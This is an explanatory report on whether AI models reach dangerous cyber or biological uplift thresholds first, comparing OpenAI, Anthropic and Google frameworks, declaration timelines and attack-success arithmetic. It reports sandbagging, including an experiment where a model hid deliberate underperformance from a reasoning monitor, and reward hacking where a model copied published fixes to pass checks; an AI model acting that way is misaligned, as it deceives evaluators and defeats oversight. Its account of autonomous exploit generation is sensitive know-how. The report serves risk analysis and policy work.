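# Cyber or biological uplift: which dangerous AI capability comes first, and when should precautions start?

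## What does it mean for an AI model to cross a dangerous threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards for a model. Thresholds mostly apply to general-purpose models, which write text and computer code, answer technical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. The abilities that make these models useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into computer systems, or obtain and use a biological weapon.

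Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind have since published their own. In 2024 the leading developers promised, in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to name the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR later counted capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. It adds that laws in California and the European Union increasingly require such policies.

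Whether the cyber or the biological ability arrives first matters because the two require different safeguards, and many safeguards take a long time to become effective after the decision to adopt them. Someone who prepares for the wrong danger first may not have the other safeguards ready when they need them.

### Uplift, and who receives it

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools otherwise available, usually the internet. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people complete a laboratory task using only the internet, while 15 out of a similar group of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Both figures are useful because a rise from 1 success to 2 in groups of this size is a doubling but adds only one percentage point.

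The comparison group matters just as much, and developers do not agree on it. For biology, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a world without generative AI in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. If 13 of the 100 people in the earlier example would have succeeded with a 2023 model, the new model's uplift shrinks from 5 points to 2. Still, a fixed baseline has a clear advantage over a moving one. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, a long run of small gains might never count as a crossing, even though users at the end could do far more than users at the start.

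Novice uplift helps people with little training, who mostly lack skills that others already have. In biology, some of what they lack is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. They need it in a wet lab, where biological work is done physically rather than on a computer. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a random member of the public, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example.

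Expert uplift is the help a model gives trained people, who might use it to make something new. Experts can also use biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data such as protein or genome sequences rather than mainly on text.

A model can also do the work itself. In a cyberattack, a model with the right software can run commands, read the results and choose its next step, while its user supplies little more than a goal. It then matters much less whether the user is a novice or an expert. Researchers test a model's ability to work this way on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model attempts an attack of many steps.

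### The developers' thresholds side by side

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each domain. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its earlier policies called similar levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Google has one "critical capability level" in each domain and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for biology. In the cyber column, a "zero-day" is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

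| Developer and level | Cyber | Biology (with chemistry, and at Google also nuclear and radiological threats) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
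| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel one without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
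| Anthropic, CB-2 | None | Stands in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one |
| Google, critical level | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google, tracked level | None | Gives the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |

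Anterola and colleagues compared version 3.0 of Anthropic's and Google's policies. By the time the paper appeared in July 2026, Google had moved to version 3.1 and Anthropic to version 3.4. The cyber findings still hold, because Google kept its cyber wording and Anthropic added no cyber threshold. The biological changes include Google's tracked level and Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of CB-2. Anthropic now describes the relevant team as having millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes. In March 2025, it had based its threshold at this level on substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. A claim that a model is below the threshold for novel weapons therefore needs a date.

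OpenAI's text dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but the old definitions are still in use. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats them almost word for word as its second and third tiers. The one addition is that the second cyber tier specifies uplift to "small organizations", whereas the High level in the older text names no attacker.

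That omission points to a broader difference between the columns. The biological thresholds mostly describe a person or team and what they could do with the model's help, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model does. Testers can check much of what those cyber thresholds describe by running the model on a cyber range, but to check the biological ones properly, they have to recruit participants and perhaps use a wet lab.

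Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, and security controls while it develops one. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text it commits to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is close to a pure tripwire, in which a capability named in advance triggers a measure agreed in advance. Google leaves more open and may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the level. For misuse, it requires remaining risk to be reduced before external release but not before internal use. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific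 advance detail" on which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a line.

Anthropic's cyber cells are empty because its policy sets no cyber threshold. Version 2.2, from May 2025, listed sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues write that Anthropic still tests cyber abilities but has made no policy commitment that the results will trigger safeguards. The company may still have cyber safeguards, or cyber rules outside this policy, since it addresses duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. But an Anthropic model cannot cross a cyber threshold in this policy, however good it is at hacking, so a history of declared crossings will undercount cyber to that extent.

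### Ability against added harm

Anterola and colleagues also sort the cyber thresholds by type. OpenAI's thresholds describe an ability, while Google's describes a consequence, which is additional expected harm. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's.

A model that can find and exploit flaws in reasonably well-defended company networks without help fits the description of High by that ability alone. To place it over Google's level, someone must also argue that attackers would get the ability, that they would attack more often or succeed more often than in a world without generative AI, and that the extra losses would be severe. The last claim might fail if defenders used the same model to repair the same flaws quickly.

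Release conditions matter for the same reason. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards on it. Anterola and colleagues expect such a model to do more harm than an equally capable one behind a monitored service, because users can copy it, retrain it and remove its protections.

The contrast is less sharp in practice than on paper. Google detects its levels through expert judgement and "early warning evaluations", which are largely tests of ability. OpenAI's biological High level includes a comparison with the tools of 2021, which its cyber level lacks. I don't expect either type to fully replace the other, because an ability is easier for an outsider to check, but harm is what people want to prevent, and estimating it takes facts about attackers that are often missing. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the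 evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### Showing that a model is over a line, and failing to rule it out

After testing a model, a developer may conclude that it is below a threshold or that it is above. Often the evidence settles neither.

Many tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't show that it has. A model that does badly on a written exam about laboratory problems, for example, is unlikely to carry a novice through the real work. A high score shows that the model knows the answers, but leaves open whether a novice using it would succeed in a wet lab. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that OpenAI does not treat passing them as proof that it has. As models improve, they pass more of these cheap tests, so the developer can no longer rely on the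 results for reassurance but still has no proof of danger. Better evidence, such as long trials by outside experts, costs more and takes longer.

OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it, which is a precautionary designation. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold: given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. A headline could easily have used the same words for both announcements, although only the second reported that Astra had met the threshold.

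When a developer concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, that conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Outsiders may later get more out of the model by using better software around it or more computing time, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. A model might also underperform when it is tested, which is known as sandbagging. Google tries to leave room for error by setting "alert thresholds" that give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold.

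The date of a precautionary designation depends on both the model's ability and the quality of the tests, which complicates comparisons between domains. If tests are worse at ruling out biological danger than cyber danger, developers will tend to apply the designation to biology sooner, even if a model is about equally close to both thresholds.

### Four meanings of "first"

A capability is declared as a precaution when a developer treats a model as having crossed the threshold for that capability because it cannot rule out that the model has. Company announcements show which capability was declared this way first, though gaps in company policies limit this evidence.

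The first capability shown in tests is the first with positive evidence that a model, or people using one, can carry out the dangerous task. For cyber, that evidence may come from a cyber range or from tests on real software under controlled conditions. For biology, the nearest equivalent is a trial comparing people who attempt laboratory work with and without a model. Even a strong result on harmless tasks would not by itself show that people could use the model to make a weapon.

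The first capability to do harm is the one that causes the first real injury or loss to which a model made a material difference. Showing that an attacker used a model is not enough, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. This is again a question about uplift, but without a comparison group.

Any forecast of which capability is likely to cause a catastrophe first depends on what counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns the death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet California's threshold through financial damage alone and still fall far short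 of Anthropic's.

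## Which domain was expected first, and in what order were thresholds declared?

### What people predicted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an early dated forecast in testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, expected that within two to three years AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". That would put the start of the danger between July 2025 and July 2026.

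Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether current models could supply the harder steps of producing a biological weapon, which people cannot find on Google or in a textbook. The models supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly a 6- to 20-fold increase per year. Extrapolating from this growth, he saw a substantial risk that models would soon fill in all the missing steps unless developers added safeguards.

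The same extrapolation would have supported a warning about cyberattacks, because more chips and better algorithms improve a model's programming as well as its biology. Amodei did name cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry as further areas of concern, but the study he described covered only biology, and he only suspected that similar misuse was possible in the other fields. He also wanted testers to put national security risks first because of their "mix of imminence and severity". Biology may have stood out in his testimony because a biological attack could be so much worse, so it is hard to tell which capability he expected first. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and covered both biology and cybersecurity.

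The forecast did fairly well on timing. Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards to a model in May 2025, two months before Amodei's window opened, though only as a precaution. By September 2026, just after the window closed, the company was stating outright that its latest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Amodei's prediction was stronger, that models might supply every missing step. The timing is also a weak test of his foresight, because Anthropic made the prediction and later decided when its own models had fulfilled it.

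Forecasts about cyber have also been wrong, and at least one expected too little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's November model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in every run it finished. Both ran without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Since specialists in testing these models can be wrong about the next few months, a forecast of which domain will lead in several years should have wide error bars.

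### The declarations in order of date

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually declares this in the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards published at release. Two system cards appeared in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses a single model that the company offers as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. It places the model above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at Critical for cyber but only at High for biology.

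Both companies released successors in November without reaching a higher level in either domain. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives OpenAI's levels for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Anthropic's decision to keep its new model below CB-2.

| Date | Model | Level declared | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
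| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biology, CBRN-3 | Precaution: Anthropic could no longer rule the level out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Precaution: OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Precaution: OpenAI could not rule the level out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Cyber, possibly Critical | Precaution: OpenAI could not rule the level out after internal tests and expert assessments |
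| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical | Finding: OpenAI cited test scores and working attacks on well-defended software |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Biology, CB-1 but not CB-2 | Judgement, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biology, High but not Critical | Precaution at High, where Astra passed three of four tests; it passed none of the four at Critical, according to OpenAI |
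| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biology, still not CB-2 | Judgement after exercises with expert teams |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Cyber, Critical; biology, High | New assessment, same levels as GPT-6 Astra |

### Precaution in both domains

Developers declared the lower threshold level for biology about nine months before they did for cyber, or about seven months before if only OpenAI's declarations count. OpenAI's first cyber designation was a precaution, as the biology declarations were. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The first models to finish such an attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, came out two months later.

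OpenAI was also unsure at first whether Astra was Critical in cyber, but it settled the question within 25 days. In biology, OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025. Fourteen months later, it still called Astra's High designation in biology precautionary and said further wet-lab studies might change its conclusion.

Anthropic's language on biology became firmer over the same period. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, and in September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 had. Anthropic was therefore saying that its model could help novices with known weapons in the same week that another leading developer said its own model might be able to. The two companies have different models and tests, but they may also require different amounts of proof before they stop calling a designation precautionary.

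OpenAI's scoring of its biological tests makes a precautionary designation more likely. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so it cannot be sure whether a model that refuses could have answered. It counts every refusal as a success to get a conservative upper bound. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's 80% mark, but it passed with 90% when refusals were counted as successes. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but a model can move closer to the threshold simply by refusing more. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to this effect. It also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are now too easy to be informative.

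### Cyber at the upper level

OpenAI based its finding that Astra was Critical on expert-led assessments in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The first of the two alternative conditions in OpenAI's definition requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and extrapolating from the published examples to "many" is OpenAI's own judgement. AISI's results on its simulated network give that judgement some outside support.

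A model at the Critical level still cannot break into everything. According to Infobae, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. However, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. If the definition of Critical had required success against targets like these, the upper cyber level would not have been declared in November 2026.

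OpenAI reported nothing comparable for biology. In its four tests for the Critical level, a model has to predict how biological molecules will behave or evolve, which is part of designing something new. Astra did not reach the mark on any of them. Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI had retired two of its three older tests because it thought the replacements were more informative and closer to the threat. The change may well be an improvement, but it leaves few earlier results to compare with Astra's.

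A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful attack, because a model can do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such sandbagging if Astra tried it covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the biological tests. But sandbagging could make a biological ability look further away than it is, whereas a working cyberattack shows that the model can carry one out.

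thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a similar worry about OpenAI's November models. He doubts that they deserve the Critical designation in biology, but he is not confident that they don't.

SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates models for biological risk, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a variant without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions and worse on some other tests. Its cyber ability clearly rose. In an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The biological and cyber comparisons use different scales, so they cannot show how far each ability is from its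 threshold. They do suggest that the biological result in September was not about to change within weeks.

### Where the companies drew their lines

The order of declarations depends on how developers define their thresholds as well as on what their models can do. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so no Claude model appears in a cyber row of the table, yet the company has restricted access to its models because of their cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's abilities "in areas like cybersecurity" to cause serious damage. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations could apply for the less restricted model through one verification programme for cyber and another for the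 life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore treats cyber as a danger comparable to biology when deciding who may use its models.

If Anthropic had used OpenAI's cyber levels, biology would probably still have come first at the lower level, High. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. GPT-5.3-Codex got about as far in February 2026, when OpenAI treated it as High. On this test alone, Anthropic might have made a precautionary cyber declaration three months before OpenAI did, which would have cut biology's lead from about nine months to six. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI also used other evidence.

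Google DeepMind's warnings came in the opposite order. In the first half of 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyber, and in August 2025 it reported an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It did not say that either model had reached the critical level. Still, the order of these alerts is a reason not to treat "biology first" as a fact about AI in general. The phrase describes the order in which two companies declared their lower thresholds, and the first declaration in each domain was a precaution.

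OpenAI's choice of baseline may also have brought its biological declaration forward. Its High level for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, while its High level for cyber requires abilities that would be impressive in any year. A model that explains laboratory problems better than a 2021 search engine has therefore gone some way towards the biological level, but a similar improvement in explaining hacking counts for much less towards the cyber level.

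### How severity affects the order

Developers have reason to declare the more harmful ability sooner, even when they are equally unsure about both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that applying safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, and that failing to apply them to a model over the threshold causes a loss of 2 units in cyber and 20 in biology. Safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is over the threshold, multiplied by the loss from leaving them off, exceeds 1. That chance has to be above 50% in cyber but only above 5% in biology. A developer following this rule could declare biology first while believing that its model was much more likely to be over the cyber threshold.

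No developer in the table published such probabilities, so nobody can say how much of biology's lead came from this kind of reasoning. Within its combined biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. Amodei's testimony also combined severity with imminence. Concern about severity probably influenced how readily the companies said that they could not rule something out.

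OpenAI declared the upper level for cyber first and kept biology at High, for the same model, in the same week and under the same framework. Differences between companies, or between an older model and a newer one, cannot explain this order. Caution about biology cannot explain it either. A developer more worried about a novel pathogen than about a cyberattack would be expected to declare the biological level on weaker evidence, which should again have put biology first. This makes the upper-level order better evidence about the models than the lower-level order is.

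It is not conclusive, because OpenAI may have set its upper biological threshold further away, and its two definitions of Critical share no common unit for comparison.

Only OpenAI has an upper cyber threshold to cross. Two companies could have declared that they had crossed an upper biological threshold, but neither has.

Mythos 5.2 might have crossed Anthropic's upper biological threshold, CB-2, if that threshold had been defined as saving experts a large amount of time. According to passages that thezvi quotes from Anthropic's assessment, 13 of 16 participants in one research scenario believed that they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic instead defines CB-2 by whether a model can stand in for rare experts, and graders never gave any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but objects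 that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put it above.

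## Why might AI help cyberattacks sooner than biological attacks?

OpenAI's upper-level declarations put cyber ahead of biology. Both the way developers train models and what an attacker has to do give reasons to expect that order. The reasons to expect biology first have more to do with how few people can make a biological weapon today and how many more could if a model supplied the skill.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

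Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure, often many thousands of times. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task suits training best when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely reflects the answer's quality, and the check can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

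Parts of hacking fit this description well. In its paper *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes training a model on one such task. The model received a program and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. Xiaomi chose this task partly because tens of thousands of confirmed cases were available, far more than for any other security task. Checking the answers was the hard part, because a large program can crash in dozens of ways and the check has to separate the intended flaw from unrelated crashes. Xiaomi decided against using a language model for the check because its results for the same answer varied from run to run. Instead, it used a simple rule that compares the type and location of the crash with the record of the original flaw. The rule always gives the same result for the same crash and takes almost no computing power.

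Checking laboratory work is much slower. Someone may have to wait days for cells to grow, and a failure could come from a bad instruction, poor technique or a contaminated sample. But a computer can mark an exam question about laboratory problems in a second. If Wei is right, models should become good at the informational parts of biological work well before they can help much with the physical parts.

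A model can learn to pass an automatic check without doing the task. In Xiaomi's ordinary coding tasks, the model sometimes found a published repair online and copied it. The company built an AI agent to look for such loopholes, and the agent kept finding new ones after each round of fixes. Some of a model's apparent progress may therefore be skill at passing tests, and copying a published answer does not help with a flaw that nobody has published.

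Developers also have a lot of code to train on. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this as one reason cyber threats are arriving faster than others. Programmers pay for models that find and repair flaws in software, and finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A developer that only wants to sell a good programming assistant will therefore also improve its model's hacking ability. In biology, less of what matters is written down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, emphasizes what a person can do at the bench, including the small decisions this involves.

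### Acting on the target and trying again

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can act directly on the target of a cyberattack, but someone using a model's advice for a biological attack still has to acquire materials, get access to equipment and make the work succeed in a laboratory.

AI can also save attackers labour by doing the work itself. Sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, as the think tank CNAS (2025) pointed out, and this has held back even states with skilled hackers. A model that only answered questions would save some of those hours, but one that carried out the attack could save most of them. An attacker can also run several copies of the model at once.

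Failed attempts often cost little money, too. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a small program that runs JavaScript, under six sets of conditions. They built more than 40 working attacks and solved most of the challenges in under an hour. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including Heelan's other simultaneous runs. He concludes that people should prepare for a future in which computing power, rather than the number of hackers, limits what an attacker can do.

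Heelan acknowledges that his target was far simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser. He ran the tests in January 2026, and OpenAI has since reported that Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser, which somewhat weakens that caveat. More computing also helps with longer attacks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount. The researchers saw no plateau.

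However, an attacker can retry freely only on a private copy of the target. Inside a live network, one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attempt. Heelan says this problem affects several tasks, including moving through a network, staying there and taking data out, and he thinks his experiments reveal less about them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because most current tests use passive systems that do nothing to stop an intruder. Results against passive systems probably overstate how well AI agents would do against a well-watched network.

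An attacker banned by one company can still switch to another. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress in the same system, which saved time and money. By contrast, a failed laboratory attempt uses up materials and weeks of work, and it may infect the experimenter.

### The argument for biology

Scarce expertise may have protected people from biological attacks more than from cyberattacks. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. Amodei fears that models will remove the need for a long education by coaching an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, as technical support staff help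 a customer fix a computer.

He would bet against an immediate attack once this becomes possible. But he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people, because the motive "only has to materialize once". One successful attack could be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that an engineered pathogen can copy itself and spread around the world, whereas conventional weapons have local effects.

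This argument is stronger about the stakes than about which capability comes first. Expertise has been scarce in cyber too, and RAND's finding that AI agents make offensive cyber operations feasible for novices suggests that this barrier is falling. Cyberattackers who have the expertise they need don't also have to do laboratory work. Many people already want to break into computers because it is profitable.

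Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack might not want to. Such an attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes months of patience. He finds this weak protection, since terrorists have been willing to spend a long time preparing. But the objection still matters for timing, because a capability could exist for years before anyone both able and willing used it.

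Amodei also reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How worrying this relative gain is depends on the original chance of success and on which parts of the work the models improved.

### An attack as a chain of steps

Anterola and colleagues treat an attack in either domain as a chain of steps, all of which have to succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the conditional chances, where each step's chance assumes that all the earlier steps have worked:

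P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The numbers below are invented. In the cyber example, the model helps equally with all five steps. In the biological example, it makes the two informational steps certain to succeed but does not help with the three physical steps.

| Invented example | Chance of each step | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, without the model | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.01 |
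| Cyber, with the model | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Biology, without the model | Informational: 0.3, 0.2; physical: 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00012 |
| Biology, with the model | Informational: 1, 1; physical: 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.002 |

The model makes the cyberattack 32 times as likely to succeed and the biological attack about 17 times as likely. These relative gains are not far apart, but the chance of success rises by 32 percentage points in cyber and by less than 0.2 points in biology. The biological attack's chance of success cannot exceed 0.002 in this example, because that is the product of the probabilities of the three physical steps. Anterola and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that very large help with the informational steps "may not substantially raise" the chance of success while the physical steps remain unlikely.

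This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model doesn't help with the physical steps. If it instead doubled the chance of success at every biological step, perhaps by helping someone work out why an experiment had failed, the overall chance of success would rise 32-fold, as in the cyber case, to 0.0038. That is nearly twice the chance that perfect help with the reading alone would give. It is uncertain whether models already give such help, though CSIS cites a wet-lab trial with mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing several stages of work.

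The product rule also helps explain why a cyber ability can seem to arrive suddenly. If all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated network attack were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish the attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On the same assumption, those results correspond to success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step, so a difference of about two points per step doubled the overall success rate.

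The steps are assumed equal only for convenience, but some evidence supports the general pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need could explain AI agents' performance on a set of research-engineering tasks. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves on its own tasks, and a constant rate of decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held steady up to a certain task length and then dropped, with strong models staying near perfect until that point.

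Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot settle whether he is right, because long tasks may also differ in difficulty. The product rule holds either way, since it allows a different chance of success at each step. But the dispute undermines any attempt to predict success on a long attack by extrapolating from a short one.

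### Repetition and alternative routes

A small chance matters less to an attacker who can try again. If an attack has a 0.01 chance of success, 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In the hypothetical cyber example, an attacker with the model's help has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. At the biological ceiling of a 0.002 chance of success per attempt, reaching 63% takes about 500 attempts, and each one needs its own materials and laboratory work.

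Attackers can sometimes repeat a single step without starting over. A step with a 0.4 chance of success, tried up to three times, succeeds about 78% of the time. If an attacker could do this at all five cyber steps, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise from 0.01 to about 0.30 without any improvement in the model, which is almost as much as the better model achieved in the table. Being able to retry after a failure is therefore one of the most important advantages cyberattackers have. Active defenders matter so much because they prevent these retries by ending an attempt at the first mistake.

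Repeated attempts can also be a reason to worry about biology. If 1,000 people each made one independent attempt with a 0.002 chance of success, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. This calculation puts numbers on Amodei's argument about millions of people, but its weak point is the assumed number of attempts. According to Anterola and colleagues, the rate of sophisticated modern attempts is effectively zero, so past attempts are little help in estimating how many people would try if the work became easier.

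These calculations assume that one attempt's failure doesn't affect the next attempt's chance of success, which is often false for AI models. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of tests in which the evaluation group METR ran models on the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. METR's tasks are not attacks, but the same pattern in attacks would change how much an attacker gains from trying again.

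In the extreme case, an average 1% chance of success could mean that a model always breaks into one network in 100 and never into the other 99. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen network would then have only a 1% chance of getting in, while one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen networks would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts therefore help a criminal who will rob anyone more than a spy who wants a particular network.

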